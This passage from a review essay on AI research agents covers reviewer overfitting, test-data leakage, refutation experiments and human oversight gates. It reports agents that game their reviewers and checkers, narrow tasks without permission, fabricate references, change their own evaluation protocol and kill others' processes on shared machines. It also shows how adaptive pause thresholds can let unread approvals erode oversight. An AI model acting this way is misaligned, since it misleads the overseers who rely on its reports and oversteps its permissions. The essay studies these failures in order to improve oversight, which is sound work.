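A general preference for model-written text cannot explain the whole result, though. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating findings. A general preference should also have raised the scores of papers from the other 34 laboratories, but those papers scored about the same as the human preprints. The judges may have responded to real replication work or to the detailed descriptions it produces, and they had no code to help them distinguish the two.

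The agents' weakness on novelty looks much larger in a second comparison. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies of continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. Among the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Similarly, 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves. The comparison favors the human papers, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

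### When the loop learns the reviewer

A critique loop often uses the same reviewer to guide revisions and to measure progress. The reviewer's score can then rise even when the work hasn't improved, which is called overfitting.

Luck can raise scores even without feedback. If four drafts are equally good and a reviewer's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will be about half a point too high on average. With ten drafts, the excess is about three-quarters of a point. A system that keeps the draft with the best score will report progress even though no draft is better than the others.

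Feedback makes the effect stronger, because the executor learns from the reviewer's comments what earns a higher score. Some revisions fix a fault and should please any competent reader, while others suit only this reviewer's preferences, perhaps for longer discussions of limitations or a particular order of sections. An executor can also learn to satisfy a reviewer without doing the work.

A reviewer that took no part in the revisions can help separate real improvement from overfitting. For example, ScientistTwo's second round of revision increased acceptances only from the automated reviewer whose comments had guided it. But a separate reviewer stops being a fair test if it is used to choose between drafts or to decide when to stop revising, because the system can then overfit to that reviewer too.

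Luo and colleagues found the same mistake in both research systems they examined. In machine learning, developers use validation data to choose between methods and keep test data for one final measurement. Each system let an internal scorer see the test results when it chose which experiment to develop or report.

To see whether this affected the choice, the researchers gave the scorer five candidates, ranked by their results on the training and validation data. In half of the trials, the test results followed the same order. In the other half, the researchers reversed them, so that the worst candidate appeared to do best on the test:

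| System | Candidate chosen | Test results in the same order | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. A system that chooses this way tends to overstate how well its method works on new data, even if every reported number is genuine. The paper may show no sign of the problem, because the rejected candidates appear only in the logs.

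An agent can also rely too heavily on a checker it wrote itself. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions by nine agents to open research problems. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 21, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission. Some agents kept trusting their checker in later reviews without asking whether it covered the original plan, and required experiments stayed missing. Rerunning the same checker would not have caught this, but comparing the finished work with the original request would have.

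### Turning criticism into experiments

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that researchers use agents mainly to look for ways a claim could fail. Researchers would report every result with the best attempt to refute it. Publishers would require a package of code and data that others can run, and reviewers would use an agent to try to refute the main claim. Thorough attempts at refutation used to take too long to be routine, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can also test it quickly.

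The society of agents came close to testing this proposal. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms by the journal's referees into scripts and ran them on the data the papers' authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

These results support the central idea, because running a criticism provides evidence that reading it does not. About half of the major criticisms overturned the conclusion. The referees' ratings were a poor substitute for the test, because 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion were labelled "minor", and an editor who ran only the major ones would have missed nearly a quarter. In 175 cases the conclusion survived, so an executor that changed its conclusion after every criticism would often have done so needlessly.

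The figures count criticisms, not papers, and several criticisms may have exposed the same flaw. A script can also be a bad test of the criticism it came from, so a conclusion may survive because the test was too weak or fail because it was unfair.

Fa and Culjak demonstrated the danger of an unfair test by giving two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both agents succeeded, even though they were required to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. An agent told to refute a claim can try acceptable analyses until one gives the desired answer, just as an agent told to support it can.

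The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that the depression score was 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood serum. The second agent estimated that it was 0.005 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect. Reading it as a refutation would repeat the mistake that agents made in 68% of their abstracts on null results.

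The more checks a reviewer agent runs on a true claim, the more likely it is to reject the claim by chance. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly overturning it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The agent should therefore state in advance which checks would count against the claim, and report every check it runs. POPPER, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues that Fa and Culjak describe, partly addresses the reverse error, accepting a false claim after many tests. It designs a sequence of tests and combines their results to limit how often it accepts a false hypothesis.

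Fa and Culjak object that POPPER, too, only analyses existing data, and the scripted criticisms have the same limitation. In the invented study of children's stories and legal documents, a reviewer agent could not separate length from difficulty by reanalysing the results. It would have to retrain the models on texts from a single source.

In machine learning, a reviewer agent can run such an experiment itself. *AIGS* (2024) describes an early version, a "falsification agent" that looks for the changes that were followed by the largest differences in performance. It then repeats the experiment several times with and without the supposed cause and decides whether the claim holds. For vitamin D and depression, the equivalent would be a trial in which some people take the vitamin and others do not. Until someone runs such an experiment, Fa and Culjak would treat the agents' findings as hypotheses,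 even if they have survived many attempts to refute them.

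## Where in a project does human judgment make the most difference?

Reviewer agents miss some faults no matter how many agents a system uses, and a researcher overseeing the system has time to check only a few things. They could spend that time on the research question, the experimental design, the interpretation of the results or the finished draft. Two 2026 experiments, one in machine learning and one in economics, varied the amount of human input while keeping the language model the same. Both reported large benefits from a few well-placed decisions, but left it unclear how much of the benefit came from human judgment.

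### Seven levels of intervention

Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw on ten machine-learning topics at seven levels of intervention, with one run per topic at each level. The levels ranged from no guidance to waiting for approval at all 23 stages. CoPilot mode included intervention at six points: literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, the draft and the final quality review. Each valid paper received a score out of 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptable.

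| When guidance arrives | Interventions | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Acceptable papers, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Only before the experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Only after the experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| At six targeted points (CoPilot) | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the end of each phase | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
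| At every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which is 87.5% for CoPilot, 50% for approval at every stage and 25% for no guidance. The last column counts all ten topics, because a project that produces no paper is also a loss to the researcher. CoPilot still leads with 7 acceptable papers, compared with 5 for approval at every stage and 2 for no guidance. If a missing paper scores zero, CoPilot's average score falls from 7.3 to 5.8, not far above the 5.2 for approval at every stage, and the average without guidance falls to 3.2.

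Ten topics are too few to establish the ranking. If CoPilot and approval at every stage were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 7 against 5 about 65% of the time. For 7 against 2, the figure is about 7%. The scores are stronger evidence than the counts. On matched topics, CoPilot's papers scored 3.21 points higher than the unguided ones and 2.16 points higher than those with approval at every stage.

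The table also shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Runs that received guidance only after the experiment followed the same process as the unguided runs up to that point, yet four of them produced no valid paper, compared with two of the unguided runs. Almost all such failures came from a lack of usable measurements, which late guidance could hardly have caused, so the difference is probably chance. CoPilot and approval at every stage also differ by two topics, so that difference could be chance too.

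The paper is also unclear about how many interventions CoPilot needed. Its results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for approval at every stage, but its text gives 19 and 29. According to an appendix, the system pauses when it is uncertain, in addition to stopping at CoPilot's six points, which may explain part of the difference. If the larger numbers are right, CoPilot needed about two-thirds as many interventions as approval at every stage, which weakens the case that a handful of decisions is enough.

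No person took part in any of these runs. According to the appendices, the system received scripted expert guidance at set stages, and Liu and colleagues leave tests with live researchers to future work. Unlike a script, a supervisor can get tired or misread a table, and must discover what has gone wrong, which is most of the job. Sun and colleagues similarly contrast these scripts with a person who challenges the work at the start and end of every loop. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps at a particular stage, whereas a real supervisor would sometimes give bad advice or none.

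The guidance may have affected the scoring as well as the papers. For the cross-validation topic, the reported scores match those from the system's own final quality review, which is one of the points where CoPilot receives guidance. The other scores may have come from the same review.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result for approval at every stage to approvals that "add noise without information", but this is hard to reconcile with their design. Approval at every stage includes all six stages that CoPilot covers, and they state that each mode receives the same guidance at the stages it covers. Those runs should have had everything CoPilot had plus 17 approvals, and a plain approval should not lower a paper's score by two points. Perhaps the guidance differed in practice, the approvals disturbed the runs, or CoPilot scored higher by chance.

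### What early and late guidance repaired

Guidance before the experiment mainly made plans feasible. On one topic, the system had planned to test 240 combinations of conditions, more than its budget allowed. The guidance script cut the plan to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But the system still overstated its results later. With early guidance alone, the average score was only a quarter of a point higher than with no guidance, and the number of valid papers was the same.

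With human guidance after the experiment, papers made claims that matched the measurements and stated honestly how far those claims applied. According to Liu and colleagues, this guidance produced some of the strongest individual papers. But it could not help a run whose experiment had failed, because editing cannot supply missing data.

CoPilot covered both halves, and its average was well above that of either half alone. This fits the idea that the two kinds of guidance depend on each other. Late guidance needs a feasible experiment to build on, and it keeps the paper's claims within what that experiment found. In the invented study of short and long texts, the researcher gave early guidance by steering the system to a newspaper archive, although this came after the first results. A reader who came in late could only have told the system to admit that the study had confused length with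 difficulty.

A separate test on 25 topics suggests that human input matters more for interpreting experiments than for running them. The test covered the code, its execution and the analysis of the results, but not a finished paper. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, the unguided version 0.596 and the second AI Scientist 0.419, so the unguided version had about three-quarters of CoPilot's lead over the AI Scientist. Guidance raised the analysis score from 0.442 to 0.523, but raised the scores for writing and executing the code by only 0.03 and 0.016.

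### Human gates in economics

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) is a system that writes economics papers from existing survey data. It stops at three gates, where a researcher chooses the question, approves the identification strategy (the argument for treating a statistical association as cause and effect), and decides whether to publish. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared HLER with a version without these gates.

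HLER also restricts the language model to tasks that need reasoning, such as proposing questions and drafting text. Fixed statistical code prepares the data and calculates the estimates. In the baseline, the model wrote its own code for those steps, and the run did not stop between stages. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their shared agents received identical prompts.

Each version completed 100 runs, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts judged whether the question was feasible with the data, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text agreed with the results:

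| Share of runs | HLER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Consistent output | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

Human oversight helped most on the most obscure dataset, a set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that oversight helps most with data the model saw least in training. As a rough measure of familiarity, they counted how often each dataset's name appeared in the medical database PubMed. The registers appeared twice, and the other three datasets appeared between 5,175 and 18,601 times. But among those three, the least familiar benefited least, so the pattern depends on a single dataset.

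### Better papers or fewer released?

In HLER, a run counted as a success if the researcher detected a flaw and withheld the paper. The experts found that 35 of the 100 runs lacked credible identification, but only 16 runs counted as failures, so at least 19 runs had a serious flaw without counting as failures.

Withholding flawed work contains the damage but does not produce sound work. In one run, HLER compared rural and urban people in China before and after a rural health insurance scheme began, to estimate whether the scheme had reduced inflammation. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and a standard check showed that they were not. Early drafts played the problem down, later rounds of automated review treated it as more serious, and the researcher finally refused to publish. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success. The refusal did keep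 a misleading claim out of circulation, but the scheme's effect on inflammation remained unknown.

HLER also improved some papers. In another run, it found that older people spent more on outpatient care after joining an insurance scheme for urban employees. People tend to join that scheme when they retire, and they often retire because their health is failing, so illness could explain both the enrollment and the spending. Over several rounds of review, the system stopped presenting the result as an effect of insurance and described it as an association.

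The published figures can be used to roughly separate the two benefits, better work and containment. At most 65 HLER runs can have produced a sound paper, because the other 35 lacked credible identification. In the baseline, 28 runs produced a sound paper. Better work therefore accounts for at most 37 of the 56 failures that HLER avoided, and containment for at least 19. The number of sound HLER papers could be well below 65 if different runs had different flaws, but it is close to 65 if the flaws mostly occurred together, as they did in the baseline.

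The failure rate is also higher when only released papers are counted. If HLER withheld at least 19 of 100 papers, it released at most 81, of which 16 were flawed. That makes the rate at least about one in five, rather than one in six.

A researcher who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero under this scoring rule. The baseline had no way to refuse a paper, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of human judgment from the effect of being able to stop. The missing control is a version in which a language model, instead of a person, decides whether to proceed at the same three gates. If it performed as well as HLER, the gates would matter more than the person who operates them. Such a study should also report how many sound papers each version withheld, because the failure rate does not show whether a gate is overcautious.

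Zhu and colleagues blinded the experts to which version had produced each run. The blinding can't have worked for withheld papers, since only an HLER record could end with a researcher's refusal.

### How much did the people contribute?

HLER differs from the baseline in its fixed code as well as its human gates. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 runs on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination. The table gives the share that failed:

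| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Code written by the model | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, averaged over the two rows, and the fixed code lowered it by 30, averaged over the two columns. The evidence for the code is also stronger, because chance would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time, compared with about 11% for the gates. Some of the gates' effect presumably came from a researcher withholding papers. On this evidence, the larger part of HLER's advantage came from the fixed code, which needs no human judgment during the run.

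In the main experiment, however, data-processing faults accounted for one failure in each version, even though the model wrote its own code in the baseline. The experts classified each failed run by its most serious fault. The largest differences were in invented references and other fabrications (21 runs in the baseline and 3 in HLER) and in text that contradicted the results (18 and 3). Fixed code may prevent some of these faults indirectly, by giving the writing agent cleaner results to describe.

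In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, gates and fixed code each seem to have partly made up for the absence of the other. The gates prevented 25 failures per 100 runs when the model wrote the code, but only 15 when the code was fixed. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that the two strengthen each other, because removing both added 50 failures per 100 runs, compared with 15 for removing only the gates and 25 for removing only the fixed code. With 20 runs in each condition, neither interpretation is secure, and Zhu and colleagues call theirs exploratory.

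Automatic checks can take over part of the work at the question gate too. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) described an earlier version of the system. When the agent that proposes questions first received a summary of the dataset's variables and their gaps, 69 of its 79 questions (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when it received only the dataset's name and a general description. With the summary, the researcher could spend the time deciding which of the feasible questions was worth asking.

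The timing of the gates also matters. In the later version of HLER, the researcher chooses the question before seeing any estimates and approves the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. This works like preregistration, in which scientists publish their analysis plan before they collect data. A researcher who has already seen an exciting result may judge the method behind it too generously, so human judgment can be more useful before the results arrive, even though the researcher has less information then.

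### A rule for dividing attention

A supervisor can spend an hour on one gate or on following the project as a whole. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the best split at each stage of the work. It uses five quantities:

- λ is the share of attention that goes to the gate, and 1 − λ is the share that goes to general oversight.
- ψ<sub>A</sub> is the productivity of attention at the gate.
- ψ<sub>Z</sub> is the productivity of attention spent on general oversight.
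- *n* is the number of candidate outputs that the agent generates at this stage, such as alternative experiment designs.
- χ describes how much the candidates vary. When χ is high, they are about equally good. When it is low, a few are far better than the rest.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the quality *Q* of the work at one stage is

*Q* = *Q*<sub>0</sub> × exp(ψ<sub>Z</sub>(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ*n* exp(−ψ<sub>A</sub>λ)).

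Here *Q*<sub>0</sub> is the quality of the agent's best candidate before any oversight. The middle factor is the benefit of general oversight. The last factor is a burden that comes from having many candidates to sort and combine, and attention at the gate reduces it. Taking logarithms gives

ln *Q* = ln *Q*<sub>0</sub> + ψ<sub>Z</sub>(1 − λ) − χ*n* exp(−ψ<sub>A</sub>λ).

Moving a little attention from general oversight to the gate costs ψ<sub>Z</sub> per unit and gains χ*n*ψ<sub>A</sub> exp(−ψ<sub>A</sub>λ). The gain shrinks as the gate receives more attention, so the best split is where gain and cost are equal. Solving for λ gives

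λ* = (1/ψ<sub>A</sub>) ln(χ*n*ψ<sub>A</sub>/ψ<sub>Z</sub>).

Suppose an agent proposes four experiment designs, with χ = 1.5, ψ<sub>A</sub> = 4 and ψ<sub>Z</sub> = 2. The expression inside the logarithm is 1.5 × 4 × 4 / 2 = 12, and (ln 12) / 4 is about 0.62. The researcher should therefore spend 62% of the attention for this stage on the gate and 38% on general oversight. With eight designs, the expression doubles to 24 and the gate's share rises to 79%. If there are still four designs but the gate is twice as productive (ψ<sub>A</sub> = 8), its share falls to 40% because it needs less attention.

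Having no gate is best when χ*n*ψ<sub>A</sub> is at most ψ<sub>Z</sub>, since the formula then gives zero or a negative number. In the example with four designs, this happens once ψ<sub>A</sub> falls to 1/3. The researcher then learns so little at the gate that every minute is better spent elsewhere. The model therefore allows for full automation of a stage, which Zhu and colleagues expect to suit familiar tasks with few candidates.

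If attention at a gate has diminishing returns, a supervisor should stop adding to it once general oversight would help more. That conclusion is common sense and would hold under many changes to the equations. The exact shares don't have that support, because nobody has measured χ, ψ<sub>A</sub> or ψ<sub>Z</sub>, and the 200 runs compared using gates with not using them and didn't test different ways of dividing attention.

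Some of the model's conclusions come only from the form that Zhu and colleagues chose:

- *More uniform candidates need more attention at the gate.* This follows from multiplying the burden by χ. It would be at least as natural to assume that a choice among similar candidates needs less care, and dividing by χ would reverse the conclusion.
- *Familiarity does not affect the split.* How well the model knows the task changes only *Q*<sub>0</sub>, which drops out of the calculation. The formula therefore gives no reason to spend a larger share at the gate on an unfamiliar dataset.
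- *Gates help most on unfamiliar tasks.* This needs a further assumption, that a run fails when its quality is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a gate doubles quality. A task at 8 rises to 16 and passes, but a very unfamiliar task at 3 rises only to 6 and still fails. The benefit is then largest for tasks just below the threshold.

The formula also treats each stage separately. If it gives 62% for one gate and 79% for another, the total is more time than the researcher has. It doesn't show whether the researcher should spend the morning on the hypothesis or the draft.

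### Where people step in during real projects

Records from projects with live researchers give some idea of which decisions they choose to make. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of an agent that designed neural networks, lists every human intervention. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. When progress stalled, a person told it to look for new structures instead of adjusting settings, without suggesting any. A person also had the agent read its whole research log at the start of each session.

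The case study in *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, shows a similar mix. People changed the goal twice, once to broaden the central thesis and once to split the work into two papers. They also handled practical problems, such as choosing hardware for calculations of different sizes and stopping the agent from killing other people's processes on shared machines. The system sorts interventions by role, which is more informative than a total because two changes of goal may affect a paper more than twenty software repairs.

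These records can't show what would have happened without the interventions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it compares a version steered by an expert with an autonomous run. In its system, a scientist can select, edit or replace the hypothesis before each round of research, which the agents then carry out by themselves. The task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. The steered version did better than the autonomous run, and only one of 106 published methods beat its predictions. With only one autonomous run for comparison, the difference could easily be due to luck, but unlike AutoResearchClaw's test, this one involved a living expert.

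DiscoveryAgent needed no steering on another task, sorting variable stars (stars whose brightness changes over time) into seven classes. On its own, it reached a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model built on features that experts had designed by hand. Both tasks had a clear score, so a clear score alone does not determine whether human direction helps. Whether it helps may depend on whether the person knows something useful that is not obvious from the data or the literature.

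Queen and colleagues chose the hypothesis as the point for human input because of earlier research on language models' ideas. These ideas look more novel than human ones when first proposed, but they are less feasible, lose much of their novelty when carried out, and resemble one another. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a study of navigation by four-legged robots, describes a related problem, in which a research loop without outside direction tends to keep refining its current best solution. Its system sends every decision about direction to an "oracle", a queryable record of one researcher's taste, so that the researcher's judgment can guide the work without the researcher being present.

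### What scientists would keep for themselves

Abdelmoneum and colleagues, who developed pAI/MSc, found that the hardest parts of research to automate included judging novelty, choosing strong baselines, checking subtle steps in proofs, and deciding whether a measurement answers the scientific question. They also include a task that is easy to overlook, deciding what the paper is really about and which evidence will persuade its readers. Organising research was easier to automate than they had expected. Their system can divide a project into theory and experiments, track unfinished work, proofread, and maintain revision logs.

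They wrote this list in March 2026 about their own system, and better models may shorten it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, suggests further reasons to keep a person involved. It reports on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many would gladly hand over large-scale data processing, coding, documentation and administration, and use the time for fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas.

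They were more cautious about accepting the results. Several checked answers against the original publications because summaries could be confidently wrong or draw only on studies that supported a favoured hypothesis. A scientist may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Ai2 groups these concerns into five dimensions of trust, which are validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Only some of these concern whether the answer is right. An agent that reads confidential patient records without permission, for example, violates privacy even if its analysis is perfect.

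Some of the scientists also worried about their own skills. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning techniques they planned to teach to future students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing from producing it.

These concerns would remain even if agents became better at research. A more capable agent may choose better baselines, but it cannot learn for a student or take responsibility for a claim on the researcher's behalf. Scientists may therefore want to keep human judgment in a different part of a project from where it is most productive. The interviews covered seventeen people from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they can't show how common these views are. They do show that scientists judge an agent by more than the quality of its papers.

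### The case for full autonomy

The strongest results without human help come from ScientistTwo. Human reviewers rated its papers about equal to accepted papers written by people. Nam and colleagues also submitted its papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer, which rated 72.1% of them as meeting a high standard for acceptance and none of the rival systems' papers as doing so. ScientistTwo's papers did not reach the level that conferences select for special attention, but they show that a system can now produce competent machine-learning papers without human guidance, which the systems that AutoResearchClaw's developers compared with theirs could not do.

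ScientistTwo starts from a problem in a published paper, so earlier researchers have already partly chosen what it studies. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had AI choose the problem too. A coding agent looked for problems in other fields to which a recent technology might apply, and a different model criticised its candidate questions. A reviewer from another model family then reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. All five runs, done on a laptop with no human input into the research, produced a paper that others could recompute. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard, which is usually less selective than that of a main conference.

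Those reviewers read only the text, which is a weak test given the evidence about text-only reviewers. Human judgment had also shaped the runs before they began. While developing the system, Fujimura tried different wordings for the short passage that names the research area, and the agent's questions changed greatly with the wording. Fujimura settled on an area after seeing the results of those 13 runs. A person who writes the instructions may influence the work more than one who watches it, and a log of interventions during the run would not record that influence.

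Another argument for autonomy is scale, since a system that runs without human attention can try many more ideas than a group of researchers could supervise. In economics, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich produces complete papers from public data without routine human intervention, and automated referees compare them with papers written by people. Zhu and Wang contrast the project with HLER and warn of invented or infeasible hypotheses.

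In AutoResearchClaw, 2 of 10 runs without human guidance gave an acceptable paper, so one acceptable paper takes about five runs, or roughly $75 at the highest reported cost of $15 a run. With CoPilot, it takes about 1.4 runs, or $21, plus nearly nine human interventions. The interventions therefore save roughly $54 in run costs, or about $6 each. Unattended runs are cheaper if an intervention takes more than a few minutes of a researcher's paid time.

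The calculation leaves out the work of finding the one acceptable paper among the five, which itself needs judgment. It also assumes that repeated runs succeed or fail independently. If they did, and each had a 20% chance of producing an acceptable paper, three attempts would succeed on about half of the topics. When Liu and colleagues made three unattended attempts at each of ten topics and kept the best paper for each, only 3 of the 10 were acceptable. With so few topics, the shortfall could be due to chance, but there may also be some topics on which the unguided system can't produce an acceptable paper, however many attempts it makes.

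Some systems can work either autonomously or with human guidance, so a project need not rely on only one. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can finish a paper alone or let a person refine the draft. A language-model judge rated its papers as strong in both cases. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) proposes that autonomous runs first screen many directions with few resources, and that people then steer the most promising ones until the results are verified. A conference accepted a paper that researchers wrote with this system, while other projects ran without human help.

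Screening of this kind depends on a reliable measure of what is promising. In some of its runs, The Agentic Scientist changed the evaluation protocol used to measure its progress. The system's developers therefore expect people to spend more time defining the task, the evaluation and the standard for passing each stage. Most of that judgment comes before the first experiment, when an unclear rule is easier to fix.

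## What keeps human supervision from becoming a formality?

A person who hands routine work to a machine still has to watch it and take over when it fails. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that handing over the work deprives people of the practice they need to take over well. Later research found that people watch a reliable machine less closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history and cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), among others. Both problems apply to research. After approving twenty sound experiment plans, a supervisor sees little reason to read the next one closely, and someone who hasn't written a training script for a year may not recognise a fault in one.

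How much people defer to a machine depends partly on how much effort it takes to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Stakes and expertise seem to matter too. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by working fast. Researchers checking their own paper have more reason to be careful, so the crowd-worker results may overstate their risk of automation bias. They are less protected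 when an agent uses a method they don't know well.

### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke a written requirement in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

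Participants repaired 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without recognising what it meant.

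In one task, an agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. Help from the system being judged is not a simple remedy either. The experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) included research guidance written by the model that people were judging, and the paper concluded that meaningful help is hard to provide when a system is right most of the time but not always.

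Participants with more programming skill repaired more of the hidden defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that pattern holds, supervisors need the skill that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason. A researcher has more at stake but also has to check longer and less familiar code. Supervision is more likely to work if the system alerts the supervisor at the right time and shows evidence that could expose a fault, and if somebody tests whether the supervisor notices faults.

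### Being asked at the right time

A visible failure made the participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task that failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. It suggests that a supervisor may be least attentive after a run of good results, which is when a fixed gate late in a smooth project would occur.

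AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause mechanism estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses for the researcher if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrides it and proceeds alone at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. If the researcher reviews carefully, this saves time at the stages the system handles well.

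The system records the same approval whether or not the researcher read the plan. Liu and colleagues describe the rule in words, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the threshold for experiment plans starts at 0.50. Each approval raises it by 0.05, and each override lowers it by 0.10. The system pauses over six plans, each with an uncertainty of 0.85, and two of them are faulty. A seventh plan, with an uncertainty of 0.70, compares children's stories with legal documents, so it cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

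| | Careful researcher | Careless researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 4 | 6 |
| Overrides | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold after six plans | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Seventh plan (uncertainty 0.70) | System pauses | System continues |

One more careless approval would raise the threshold to 0.85, and the system would no longer pause even for plans like the first six. The error would then be hard to undo because the system learns only from its pauses, and without one the researcher has no chance to override the plan.

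Random audits would break this cycle. The system could pause over one plan in ten, regardless of how uncertain it is. Suppose 50 plans would otherwise go through unseen and a fifth of them are faulty. A random audit of five would have a 69% chance of including at least one faulty plan, and each rejection would lower the threshold. Audits would also catch some plans that the system is confidently wrong about, which SmartPause can't do at any threshold.

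An audit is useless if the researcher approves it unread, so the system could ignore approvals from anyone who hasn't opened the relevant files. It could also halve the weight of an approval every 30 days, as AutoResearchClaw already does with the lessons it stores from earlier runs.

Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately. It was active in the CoPilot runs, but those runs used scripted responses, so they could not show what happens when a person stops reading.

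Too many pauses also waste time. Sun and colleagues report that AGON sometimes stopped to wait for a human decision when it already had everything it needed, and lost a night of computing time. To limit interruptions, AGON's messaging interface sends progress notes at milestones and asks a question only when agents fail repeatedly, when equipment is unavailable, or when agents cannot settle a major scientific decision from the files.

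Other triggers besides uncertainty also make sense. In another case Sun and colleagues describe, the system submitted a job it expected to take five hours and scheduled its first check for the end of that time, but the code crashed after five seconds. A researcher would have looked after a few minutes, because new code usually fails early.

### What the supervisor can see

A supervisor of pAI/MSc can add instructions or files during a run, or restart it from a named stage. Because the system saves its state after every completed stage, the researcher in the study of text length could add the newspaper archive and restart from the experiment design without redoing the literature review. The system also records spending and the messages agents send one another.

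Abdelmoneum and colleagues warn that a resumed run may produce different outputs from a fresh one, so a better result after a human steers the run may be partly due to chance.

These controls don't help a supervisor who hasn't noticed a problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of what people notice when overseeing an agent that browses the web. One task in the first study was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, in six attempts, was that the agent had estimated a youth ticket price it could not find. Three of those six participants noticed.

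The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished task. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, another a written answer with links to evidence. The third was a list of the task's requirements and of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether each answer was correct:

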